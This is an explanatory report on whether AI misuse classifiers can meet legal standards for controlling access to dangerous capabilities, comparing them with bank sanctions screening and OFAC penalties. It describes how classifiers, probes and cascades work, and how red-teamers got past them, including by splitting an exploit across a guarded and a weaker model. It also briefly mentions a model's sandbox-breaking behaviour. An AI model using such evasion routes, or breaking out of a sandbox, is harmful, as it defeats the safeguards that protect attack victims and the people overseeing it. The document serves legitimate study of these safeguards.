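# Can misuse classifiers meet legal standards for controlling access to dangerous AI capabilities?

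## What is a misuse classifier, and when does the law call a control adequate?

A misuse classifier is an automated system that scores a request to an AI model, the model's answer or the model's internal activity for likely misuse. It blocks, reroutes or flags anything that scores above a threshold. Companies that sell access to large language models (AI systems that read and write text and computer code) run these classifiers because the most capable models could help someone break into a power company's network or make a virus more dangerous. The classifiers let some harmful requests through and stop some harmless ones.

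Access to some AI capabilities now depends on misuse classifiers. The AI company Anthropic offers a single model under two names, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Claude Fable, because strong safeguards cover cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos is available to organisations that apply for it. The safeguards therefore control who gets which capability, as licences do in other trades. Governments have started to ask whether they do this well enough, and in June 2026 the United States put export controls on both models after a report of a way around Fable's safeguards. Whether an error-prone classifier could satisfy the law depends partly on how the classifier works and partly on which legal sense of "adequate" applies.

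### One request and the layers it meets

Suppose a user pastes in two thousand lines of web server code and types "find the flaws in this code". Both the person who maintains the server and a person planning to attack the companies that run it would type that. Requests like this are dual-use because the same help serves defence and attack.

After relaunching Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published a list that sorts cyber requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, and benign use. The web server request could belong to any of the last three. Fixing a simple or known flaw is benign, and finding a flaw that other tools already find is low-risk. Finding one that other widely available models cannot find is high-risk, and Anthropic aims to block it. A check on the request alone can't determine which group it belongs to, because the user's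 words are the same in each case. The group depends on how well hidden the flaw is, which nobody knows until someone finds it.

The model's own training is the earliest layer. Developers train a model on examples of refusals and reward it for declining dangerous requests. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from an industry body, says that a model that refuses a blunt request may comply when the user rephrases it, splits it into steps or puts it in another setting. Some developers vary the strictness by user. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more readily when it has flagged a user as potentially high risk. A model would probably not refuse the web server request at this stage, since finding bugs is much of what programmers want a coding model for.

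The classifiers come next. On Fable, they are separate AI systems from the model they guard. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. The pasted code could therefore trigger a block even if the sentence above it would not. The checks continue while the model writes, so a classifier can cut off an answer that starts with remarks on sloppy error handling and moves on to a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw).

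When a request to Fable is blocked, a less capable model usually answers instead, which is called a fallback. For cybersecurity requests, that model is Claude Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice and a label showing which model replied. In November, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 keeps this arrangement. Developers who use Fable's programming interface have to set up the fallback themselves; otherwise, a blocked request stops. Where fallback works, the server's maintainer still gets a list of flaws, though perhaps without the deepest ones. A false alarm then inconveniences the user less than a refusal would, so the provider can tolerate more of them.

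Some misuse can only be detected later. An attacker might submit the server code one function at a time from five accounts, so that no single request looks bad. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on models of this class, partly to find attacks spread across many requests. An earlier Anthropic safeguards plan describes "more powerful offline classifiers" that search for jailbreaks after the model has responded. Reviewing logs can stop the next request and improve the classifier, but it cannot take back an exploit the model has already provided.

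The last layer is action against the account. The Frontier Model Forum lists ending the session, sending the material to a human reviewer and, in severe cases, going to the police.

### Scores, errors and jailbreaks

A misuse classifier gives each request or answer a score for how likely it is to involve misuse, which is often read as a probability. The system acts when the score is above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the system stop more harmful requests and answers, but also more harmless ones.

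A false positive is a harmless request that the classifier blocks or flags. A false negative is a harmful request that it lets through. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of harmful requests that it catches, and the base rate is the share of all requests that are harmful. Suppose 20 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and the classifier stops 18 of them along with 400 harmless ones. The base rate is 0.02%, the detection rate is 90%, and there are two false negatives and 400 false positives.

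Some false positives are intentional. Anthropic sets its thresholds to catch requests that it believes are probably harmless, which can include a maintainer's legitimate work, so that fewer harmful requests from other people get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of requests the safety margin and describes Fable 5's as much larger than that of any earlier launch.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. It is narrow if it unlocks only a few harmful tasks and universal if it unlocks a whole class of them. A narrow jailbreak might get Fable to hunt for one type of flaw in one type of program. A universal one would also get it to produce exploits and help an attacker move through the victim's network. Anthropic adds a milder case, in which the jailbreak unlocks only material within the safety margin, which was probably harmless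 anyway. The number of jailbreaks is therefore of little use without knowing what each one unlocks.

A jailbreak is a repeatable method of getting past a classifier, whereas an ordinary false negative may be an accident of wording. Someone can reuse a jailbreak, sell it or post it online, and a detection rate measured on everyday traffic does not capture that risk.

### Three kinds of legal duty

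In a case where the attack succeeds, the person who pasted the server code lives in a country under US embargo, opened the account with false details and uses a jailbreak. The classifier scores the request 0.3, below the threshold of 0.5, so the model returns a working exploit. We assume here that a rule forbids giving that person the exploit without a licence.

Strict liability makes a company liable for a prohibited outcome no matter how much care it took to avoid it, so under this standard the provider has broken the rule. US sanctions law applies strict liability in civil cases. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces sanctions, can impose civil penalties on a person who did not know about the violation and had no reason to know, according to Chambers' *Sanctions 2026*. OFAC has taken the same position on ransom payments to hackers, according to WorldECR's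 *OFAC*, a trade-press report.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* applies the same reasoning to AI. It argues that civil export liability is also strict, so a developer would not automatically escape liability for an export that a user caused by jailbreaking its model. This argument holds only if the developer counts as the "exporter". The article defends that as the best reading of rules that regulators wrote for shipments and emails, but the responsible agencies had given no authoritative guidance on the point when it was published.

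Other rules depend on what the provider knew or had reason to know. In criminal sanctions cases, Chambers notes, the government typically has to show a wilful or knowing violation. Under this type of rule, whether the exploit puts the provider in breach depends on the provider's records. If the account had tripped the classifier nine times that week and nobody had opened the review queue, an investigator could argue that the provider had reason to know. If the jailbreak was new and the account had no history, that argument would be weak. Such rules can discourage record-keeping, because a provider could later be accused of ignoring any score or flag it stored. But a provider that stores nothing gives up its best means of catching the attacker and looks as if it preferred not to know.

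A programme duty is a legal duty to run a reasonably designed system of controls, and one failure does not by itself breach it. For example, US anti-money-laundering law requires banks to maintain a compliance programme with internal controls, independent testing and staff training. A bank can meet this duty in full and still process a drug dealer's payment. Likewise, a single exploit that gets past a well-built, well-run classifier need not put the provider in breach. Hundreds of similar misses after an outside tester had reported the gap would be much stronger evidence of a breach. The duty also applies before anything goes wrong, so a provider that switched its classifiers off for a weekend could be in breach even if no attacker noticed.

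Under strict liability, a classifier that detects 99% of misuse allows fewer violations than one that detects 90%, but neither rate is a defence to the violations that remain. Under a programme duty, the law regulates the programme itself, so these detection rates are evidence of whether it is adequate.

### What "adequate" can mean

People who call a control adequate may be answering any of three questions: whether a violation occurred, how severely authorities should punish it, or whether the control system met the standard set for it.

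Sanctions law and anti-money-laundering law treat a company's controls differently. OFAC's regulations do not require a company to have a formal compliance programme. But *A Framework for OFAC Compliance Commitments* states that OFAC may reduce a civil penalty if the company had an effective programme at the time of the violation, and may consider the programme when deciding whether the case is "egregious". The programme does not excuse the violation itself. By contrast, a bank supervisor can find an anti-money-laundering programme deficient without identifying any criminal payment.

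A provider could get a lower penalty by showing that its classifier was as good as any in the industry, and still have broken the law. Two sides can't settle whether classifiers are "good enough" if one means good enough to reduce the penalty and the other means good enough to avoid a violation.

Auditors distinguish a control's design from its operating effectiveness, which is whether it worked in practice over a period. OFAC's framework covers both. Under it, companies should select and calibrate their software to fit their risks, and routinely test that the programme is "working as designed". OFAC's list of past failures includes companies whose screening controls may have been well designed but failed in practice because the companies had not loaded the latest sanctions list into their software.

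AI providers have their own versions of this problem. When Anthropic updated Fable's biology classifier on August 6, 2026, the new version went live in its own apps and developer platform first, with the versions hosted by Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. For a time, the classifier's behaviour depended on where the customer had bought access. The update loosened the classifier, so the delay left some customers with stricter checks than Anthropic intended. A delay in shipping a fix for a jailbreak would leave some with weaker checks than intended. Testers' attacks before launch are therefore good evidence about a control's design, but much weaker evidence that the current version was running on every platform in the third month after launch.

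### Matching a list and judging intent

Sanctions screening seems like the natural model for a misuse classifier, because both use software to check a huge flow of mostly innocent activity for rare forbidden cases. The two differ most in what counts as an error.

Screening software can miss an entry on a sanctions list. OFAC gives examples of filters that did not recognise "Habana" for Havana, "Kuba" for Cuba or "Soudan" for Sudan. An auditor can later compare the customer with the list and establish that the filter should have flagged the match. OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* has a section on sanctioned persons who appear on no list, and sanctions can apply to a company because of who owns it. Ownership is also a matter of fact, though it may be hard to trace.

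No comparable register of harmful requests exists. Anthropic wrote its four categories and has said that they may change. They also depend on what other tools can do. To illustrate its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in widely used software. It would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but the same behaviour rates zero today because every scanner detects it.

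Providers also change which requests they block. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false positives. Fable 5.2 then blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests, according to Pogorelec, while Anthropic maintained that the safeguards were as robust as before. A drop like that can come from a more accurate classifier, a more lenient rule, or both, and the total does not show how much each contributed. To interpret a provider's false negative rate, a reader first needs to know who decided which requests were harmful, and under which month's policy.

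Whether a request is legitimate can also depend on who is asking. For high-risk work such as exploit development, Anthropic writes that the legitimate case differs from the harmful one by "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Export law likewise depends on who receives the information and where. Just Security gives the example of a piece of technical information that may need no licence when it goes to a Canadian in Canada, may count as a "deemed export" when it goes to a South African in the United States, and may be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on US soil, which the law treats as an export. The text of a request rarely establishes who the user is, where they are or what authorization they have, and a user with bad intentions will lie about these things.

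In July, Anthropic chose to block high-risk work on Fable 5 for everyone until it had better ways to limit access to "known good actors". By October it had a partial substitute, the *Cyber Verification Program*. The program lets an approved penetration-testing firm, which customers pay to attack their own systems, develop exploits with Mythos. A user without approval who sends the same request to Fable should expect it to be blocked.

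## How do misuse classifiers work, and how often do they fail?

Before a developer can train a classifier to block exploit development or virus design, somebody has to write down what falls under each heading. Anthropic calls that document a constitution. It consists of rules, in ordinary language, about which content the classifier should stop and which it should let through. (Anthropic uses the same word for its statement of how Claude itself should behave, which is a different document.)

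### From rulebook to threshold

AI models then write many sample conversations based on the rules, some forbidden and some allowed. Developers need these synthetic examples because real requests for help with nerve agents are scarce. They further train a small language model on the labelled examples until it can score new conversations.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one round of this work. Over several weeks that summer, the company rewrote the constitution for its biology classifier and spelled out harmless uses in detail. It asked internal and outside experts for comments, made new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. For cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, staff started with a collection of harmful exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried them most. They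 then kept adding attacks that automated attackers had devised. They gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works by itself, because those make widespread abuse possible.

The developer still has to choose a threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, set most of its thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT logs. It then measured how many attacks got through. A developer who works in this order chooses the refusal rate on ordinary traffic and has to find the detection rate by testing.

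### Reading the answer together with the question

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, published in 2025, used one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the model's answer. They refused 0.38% of real requests and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23%. Cunningham and colleagues write that these burdens limited where Anthropic could use them.

Testers also learned to exploit a gap between the two classifiers. A classifier that sees only the answer cannot tell whether "Warm the liquid gently and add the powder a little at a time" comes from a cookbook or from instructions for a chemical weapon.

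The January 2026 design closes much of that gap with an exchange classifier. It scores the prompt first, then scores the answer in small batches as the model writes it, taking the prompt into account each time. Testers found less than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt as they did in the 2025 design, but the new version cost 50% more to run because a larger classifier had to process every word of output.

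### A cheap check on everything, a costly one on a few

Most traffic is obviously harmless, so the next step was a two-stage cascade, in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a better, more compute-intensive classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little computing time and the user never notices, so the developer can set that stage's flagging threshold very low. The first cascade tested sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

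The final version replaces the cheap classifier with a probe, which works on the guarded model's own internal activity. As a language model processes each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes thousands of intermediate numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here the a's are activations, the w's are weights and b is a constant. The formula 1/(1 + e^−z) turns z into a probability between 0 and 1. A single odd token can make z spike, so the system averages z over recent tokens and reacts only when the signal persists.

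A probe uses activations the model already computes, so it adds very little computation. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

When the probe raises an alarm, a separate classifier reads the exchange and the system combines the two verdicts:

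final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are z values. Suppose the probe gives 2, a probability of about 88%, and the classifier gives −1, or about 27%. The combined score is 0.65, or about 66%, and the threshold determines whether that score triggers a block. Combining them helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. In the researchers' tests, the pair let fewer attacks through than either did alone. By itself, however, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

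Anthropic ran the finished system in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025. The probe sent about 5,500 of every 100,000 requests to the second stage, and the system flagged 50. This 0.05% is a flag rate, though people usually quote it as the false positive rate. It includes any harmful requests that the system caught correctly, so false positives made up at most 0.05% of traffic.

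OpenAI has also used a cascade. Its first tier for GPT-5 was a fast classifier that checked only whether the content concerned biology. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with their own first stage, which looks for jailbreak attempts. The difference has since narrowed, because the probe on Fable 5.1 escalates anything it flags as related to cybersecurity, much like a topic filter.

### What paid attackers found

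Anthropic tested each design by red-teaming, which means having people attack it. Participants tried to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $35,000. A language model graded the answers against a checklist. A finding counted as high-risk if a single method got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

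| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Attack attempts | High-risk findings | Findings per 1,000 attempts | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 pair, as later rebuilt | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 28 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

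The final design clearly costs far less to run. Its improvement in false positives is smaller than the usual comparison of 0.38% with 0.05% suggests, because Anthropic's rebuilt version of the 2025 pair had already reached 0.073%, and the two intermediate designs refused fewer requests than the final one.

The robustness ranking is probably right, but the exact ratios could easily be off. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made only one high-risk finding, which took 30 hours. A second would have doubled the rate. The systems tested also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed half the questions and the reward scheme along the way.

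Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak of the final system, meaning one that got it to answer all eight questions. Skilled testers have found universal jailbreaks of other guarded models within tens of hours, and four against the 2025 design took 27 hours on average by the testers' own estimates. Nobody found one in the two-stage cascade's bounty either, but experts working outside that bounty then found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether a bounty turns up a universal jailbreak therefore depends partly on who takes part.

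A jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse. Two attacks on the older design cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science exam from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. An attacker who gets past the classifier may therefore get incorrect chemistry. But the two scores suggest that some attacks damage answers much less than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find less damaging ones.

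Some failures found during testing came from ordinary software bugs, which could work as jailbreaks, rather than from classification errors. If a provider trained an excellent classifier but connected it badly to the rest of the system, measuring the classifier alone would not reveal the problem.

### How Fable 5 sorts cyber requests

Almost nobody should get full answers to the weapons questions in those tests. Deciding what to block is harder in cybersecurity because defenders do much of what attackers do. Anthropic's July 2026 list sets a different rule for each of its four categories.

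| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, writing malware, hiding from antivirus software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, moving between machines inside a network, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
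| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find, testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it, teaching | Allow, with some accidental blocks |

Anthropic prohibits a technique if it helps attackers much more than it helps defenders. It concedes that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, including methods of evading detection. If Fable blocks a security team that is using these methods to test its own alarms, Anthropic will count the block as correct, even though the team will consider it a false positive.

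The safety margin includes much of the low-risk category and part of the benign one, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

The cyber classifiers do not cover some harmful requests, such as scams without malware or the theft of cryptocurrency wallets, though separate classifiers may catch some of these. If Fable helps with a fraudulent email, that failure is not counted in the cyber classifier's detection rate.

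Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, now lets any user look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but still blocks the same search in compiled programs. Defenders usually have their own source code, while attackers often have only the compiled version. The person who pasted two thousand lines of web server code and asked for its flaws should now get an answer from Fable itself, though a follow-up request for a working exploit is still blocked.

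### How the blocking changed between June and November

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June with almost all biology queries blocked. It said it did this because harmful and useful biology can look alike until late in the work. Vaccine makers grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom. The company says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, including for people with no interest in biology.

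At launch, Anthropic reported that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. The rate varied widely between users, from novelists who might never see a fallback to biologists who would see them constantly. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, told the trade magazine CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Anthropic said it wanted to support these defensive tasks.

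The 5% can't be compared directly with the 0.05% from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, because the 5% is a share of sessions, which may each contain hundreds of requests, and the 0.05% is a share of single requests. Fable's classifiers also cover cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities, while the earlier system covered only weapons of mass destruction.

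In late June, the classifier that Anthropic retrained after the US export order blocked more harmless coding requests, but the August update cut biology fallbacks, in which a weaker model answers instead, by about 85%. Most questions about lab results, symptoms and coursework then went through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so professional biologists gained little. Anthropic wrote that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but did not say how often it would miss such requests.

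Version 5.1 brought a further cut of roughly 60% in cyber interventions per session for some users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Axios also lists 85% fewer biology interventions. This figure probably repeats the August reduction, since Anthropic deployed 5.1 with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. Version 5.2 came out in November, with the 55% drop in blocked requests that Pogorelec reported.

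Oddly, Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 as having both a wider safety margin and fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. The looser rule on source code may account for some of the drop, but the count also depends on how false positives are defined. The 5.1 system card defines them as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Read literally, that excludes harmless requests inside the margin, which Anthropic blocks on purpose, but the July list counts such blocks as false positives. A regulator who asked for the false positive rate would have to specify which definition it meant.

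### What is known about misses

These release-to-release percentages all describe blocks that users noticed, partly because customers complain about false positives and may switch to a competitor. Blocks are also easier to check because each one leaves a record, whereas a false negative looks like any other answered request until a reviewer, a victim or the police find out what the user did with the answer. To measure the detection rate on real traffic, developers would need to know how many harmful requests were among the millions that passed, so they estimate the rate from tests instead.

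Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports the most direct test. Anthropic ran the classifiers on harmful examples from every prohibited and high-risk cyber category and measured the share they flagged. Fable 5.1 got the maximum score. In a companion test, on finding flaws in compiled programs, the safeguards of a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, let some harmful requests through, so such tests can expose a weak classifier. But a maximum score can't show how much better a classifier could be, or how it would handle an approach the test's makers never thought of.

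The model does noticeably worse without classifiers. Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 clearly harmful requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas, with its classifiers and usual safety instructions switched off. About 94.7% of its answers were harmless, and graders marked the rest, roughly one in 19, as harmful. The grading was strict, and many of the failures were answers that discouraged drug use but then gave too much practical detail. Still, harmful answers would get through at about this rate if training were the only safeguard.

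Attack tests come closer to what a determined criminal would do. The bug bounty before Fable 5's launch ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. For Fable 5.1, the security firm Gray Swan used an automated attacker to seek answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and got useful information on two, both dual-use. Another firm, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that it could turn into a weapon.

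The result that is hardest to categorize came from Trajectory Labs, which spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1. Its testers never got a complete exploit from Fable alone, but in four sessions they produced a working one by combining Fable's answers with help from a weaker model. Fable's answers looked educational or defensive, and Anthropic's policy allowed each of them. The weaker model supplied the critical steps, and Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help.

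By Anthropic's rules, the classifier made no error in those four sessions. Judged by what the user obtained, it failed four times, or perhaps not at all if the weaker model could have done the work alone. A detection rate for single requests can't show which count is right, because the harm came from the combination.

Comparing providers is even harder, because a tester would have to run the same harmful requests through Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's classifiers and apply one definition of harm. Otherwise the company with the narrowest definition would look the most accurate. One outside partner found that Fable 5 had the most robust cyber safeguards of any model it tested, though the only comparison models Anthropic named were two of its own. Fable complied with none of the partner's harmful single requests, even when the partner applied 30 publicly known jailbreaks.

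### The November 2026 release pause

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Its chief executive announced the decision in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause is separate from a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model.

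The pause covers new models, so Fable 5.2, then three weeks old, stayed on the market. Anthropic was evidently willing to rely on its current filters for that model but not for a successor. This makes sense if the successor is more dangerous. Each false negative would then do more harm, so the same detection rate that was acceptable in November could be too low for the next release.

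## How do regulators judge sanctions screening and transaction monitoring?

Banks have run error-prone detection software under government supervision for decades, and regulators have fined many of them over it. The software comes in two main kinds. Sanctions screening checks customers and payments against lists of people and organizations that banks are forbidden to deal with, usually before the money moves. Transaction monitoring searches payments, usually afterwards, for patterns that suggest money laundering or other crime. Both produce alerts that bank staff investigate.

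### Approximate matches and false alerts

A filter that accepted only exact matches would miss a listed person whenever a clerk typed the name slightly differently. Screening software therefore scores how alike two names are. One simple method counts the single-character changes that turn one name into the other:

similarity = 1 − (changes needed ÷ length of the longer name)

"Krimea" needs one change in six characters to become "Crimea", so the pair scores 0.83. "SIS DOO" and "SIS d.o.o.", two spellings of a Slovenian company's name, score 0.70 if the software ignores capitals but counts the dots. "Maria Lopez" and "Mario Lopez" score 0.91. A bank that sets its alert threshold at 0.80 would catch the misspelt Crimea, miss the company and flag Maria Lopez, who may have no connection with Mario. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 would catch the company but also flag many more people like Maria.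 Deleting the dots before comparing the names would catch the company with far fewer extra alerts. Commercial filters combine several such methods, including comparisons of how names sound.

Transaction monitoring relies on rules that banks call scenarios. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so launderers often keep their deposits just below that. A scenario might flag any customer who makes at least four cash deposits of between $8,000 and $10,000 in a month, but it would miss a launderer who makes only three.

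Most alerts do not lead banks to file a suspicious activity report with the government. The best-known figures come from a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large US banks. In 2017, 19 of its members reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports. If each report came from a single alert, 96% of alerts produced no report. The true share could be somewhat lower, because several alerts can lead to one report. A decision not to report also does not prove that the customer was innocent.

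The 96% is the share of alerts that are false, which is little guide to how often the software flags harmless customers. The hypothetical misuse classifier that stopped 18 harmful requests and 400 harmless ones has the same share of false alerts, although it stopped only 0.4% of harmless requests. When crime is rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alerts. Bank regulators tolerate this, partly because a false alert in transaction monitoring usually takes some of an analyst's time and the customer never hears of it. A false match in sanctions screening is more like a blocked AI request, because it can delay someone's payment.

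### How OFAC sets a penalty

Liability is strict, so a bank that pays a person on OFAC's sanctions list is liable even if it has a good screening filter. Clifford Chance noted in *The New York Department of Financial Services Finalizes Regulation Clarifying Transaction Monitoring* (2016) that no federal regulation expressly required banks to have a filter, although bank examiners expected it.

OFAC's 2019 compliance framework describes what OFAC hopes to find when it investigates a company. Mondaq's *New OFAC Guidance on Compliance Programs* lists the five components: management commitment, risk assessment, internal controls, testing and auditing, and training. Managers have to give compliance staff enough money and authority, and the company has to work out where it might deal with sanctioned people. Screening software falls under internal controls, but the framework doesn't require any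 particular software or level of accuracy.

The penalty depends mainly on whether the company reported the violation voluntarily and whether OFAC considers the case egregious. OFAC gives most weight to whether the company acted wilfully or recklessly and whether it knew what was happening, as JD Supra's *Applying OFAC’s Sanctions Enforcement* explains. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export and Sanctions Penalties Increased* sets out the four base penalties from which OFAC starts.

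| | Company disclosed the violation | Company did not disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Half the transaction value, up to a cap | An amount from a fixed schedule, up to a cap |
| Egregious | Half the legal maximum | The legal maximum |

Under the emergency-powers statute behind most US sanctions, the maximum civil penalty per violation is $377,700 or twice the transaction value, whichever is greater. OFAC (2025) set the dollar figure in January 2025, and it still applies because a government shutdown left officials without the price data for a 2026 adjustment, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*. The penalty schedule in OFAC's *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (appendix A to 31 CFR part 501) starts at $1,000 for a transaction worth less than $1,000, rises to $10,000 for one worth between $1,000 and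 $10,000, and continues upward in steps.

Suppose a payment company's filter misses a listed trading firm, and the company makes 40 payments of $6,000 to it:

- If the company discloses the payments and the case is not egregious, the base penalty is 40 × $3,000 = $120,000.
- If it does not disclose them, the schedule gives 40 × $10,000 = $400,000.
- If the case is egregious but disclosed, the base penalty is 40 × $188,850 = $7,554,000.
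- If the case is egregious and undisclosed, it is 40 × $377,700 = $15,108,000.

OFAC then adjusts the base penalty. Besides the reduction for an effective compliance programme, it may give further credit if the programme led the company to fix the problem. The programme could matter much more when OFAC decides whether the case is egregious. In this example, that decision changes the penalty by a factor of 63 for a company that disclosed the violation.

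A request to an AI model has no obvious transaction value. Suppose a provider sells a sanctioned user 500 answers at four cents each. If the provider discloses this and the case is not egregious, half the value comes to $10 in total. If it does not disclose it, the schedule's lowest step gives $1,000 an answer, or $500,000. Yet one of those answers might be a working exploit that is worth a great deal to the user. Where invoices do not settle the value, the guidelines allow OFAC to consider the market value of the service or the benefit to either side, so OFAC could try to price the exploit itself. It would also have to decide whether 500 answers in one afternoon are 500 violations or one. (The Commerce Department has separate penalty rules for exports.)

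### Apple and Amazon

In February 2015, OFAC listed SIS d.o.o., a Slovenian software company, and its owner under its drug-trafficking sanctions. Apple already sold the company's apps. Apple's screening tool did not match the listed name to "SIS DOO", the name in its records. The tool also missed the owner, because Apple recorded him as an account administrator and screened only the people it recorded as developers.

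Apple took about two years to improve its tool, find the match and report itself. By then it had made 47 payments connected with the apps. OFAC valued the transactions at $1,152,868 and judged the case non-egregious, which set the base penalty at $576,434. Apple settled in November 2019 for $466,912, 19% below the base penalty. OFAC counted several points of failure in Apple's programme against it and gave credit for the fixes, which included screening for spelling variants and company suffixes.

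Amazon paid OFAC $134,523 in July 2020 after its software failed to flag orders to addresses in "Krimea" and accepted orders from people who worked at Iranian embassies. Better approximate matching would have fixed the Crimea problem, but the software had also missed several hundred correctly spelled names and addresses of people on OFAC's list, which suggests a more basic fault. Because Amazon had reported itself and the case was not egregious, the base penalty was half the orders' total value of about $269,000. OFAC settled for the full base penalty.

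OFAC could calculate these penalties without knowing either company's error rate. Amazon processes billions of orders, so its detection rate could have been very high or very low, and the formula would have given the same result. Both penalties were trivial for companies of this size, though each could have been far larger if the company had hidden the problem. The legal maximum was about $74 million for Apple and more than $1 billion for Amazon.

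### New York's rules for the detection system

New York's Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) regulates the detection system itself. Its Part 504 rule has applied to state-licensed banks, money transmitters and cheque cashers since January 2017. The main requirements, in section 504.3 (text on Justia), apply only "to the extent they are applicable" to the institution.

Each institution has to base its system on its own risk assessment and match its monitoring scenarios to its products and customers. A company that sends small sums to customers' relatives abroad needs different scenarios from a bank that finances shipments of machinery. A software vendor's scenario left on its default settings would be hard to defend under this clause. The institution also has to update its monitoring when laws or regulators' warnings change.

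Testing must cover the whole system, before and after launch. For transaction monitoring, testers follow the data from the original records, through the payment-type codes, to the alert. For sanctions screening, they also check whether the list and the threshold settings suit the institution's risks. Testing only the matching formula would not be enough, because the formula may work as designed and still miss a match when half the name is absent from the record.

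The institution has to write down its current scenarios, the assumptions behind them and their thresholds, and keep analysing whether they still make sense. An examiner can therefore ask why a cash scenario starts at $8,000 instead of $6,000 and expect to see the reasoning. The institution must also have separate written procedures that cover who investigates an alert, who decides what happens next and how they record the decision.

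The data clauses require the institution to identify every source of relevant data, check that the data are accurate and make sure they reach the software complete. Other clauses require it to control changes to the system, choose vendors through a proper process, train staff and fund this work. If it finds something that needs material improvement, it must document the problem and the planned fix, and let NYDFS inspect the record.

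The proposed rule was stricter and would have banned institutions from changing the system to reduce the number of suspicious activity reports, or because they lacked the staff to review the alerts. The marked-up comparison in NYDFS's *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications* shows that the department replaced this ban with the duty to document repairs. The department also changed a footnote on approximate matching, which had required technology "adequate to capture prohibited transactions" and in the final version asks for technology "reasonably designed to identify" them. WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance with AML Transaction Monitoring* (2016) notes that the department moved to a reasonableness standard after comments from the industry. A single missed payment could have been evidence of a breach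 under the draft wording, but the final wording lets an institution point to a sensible design in its defence.

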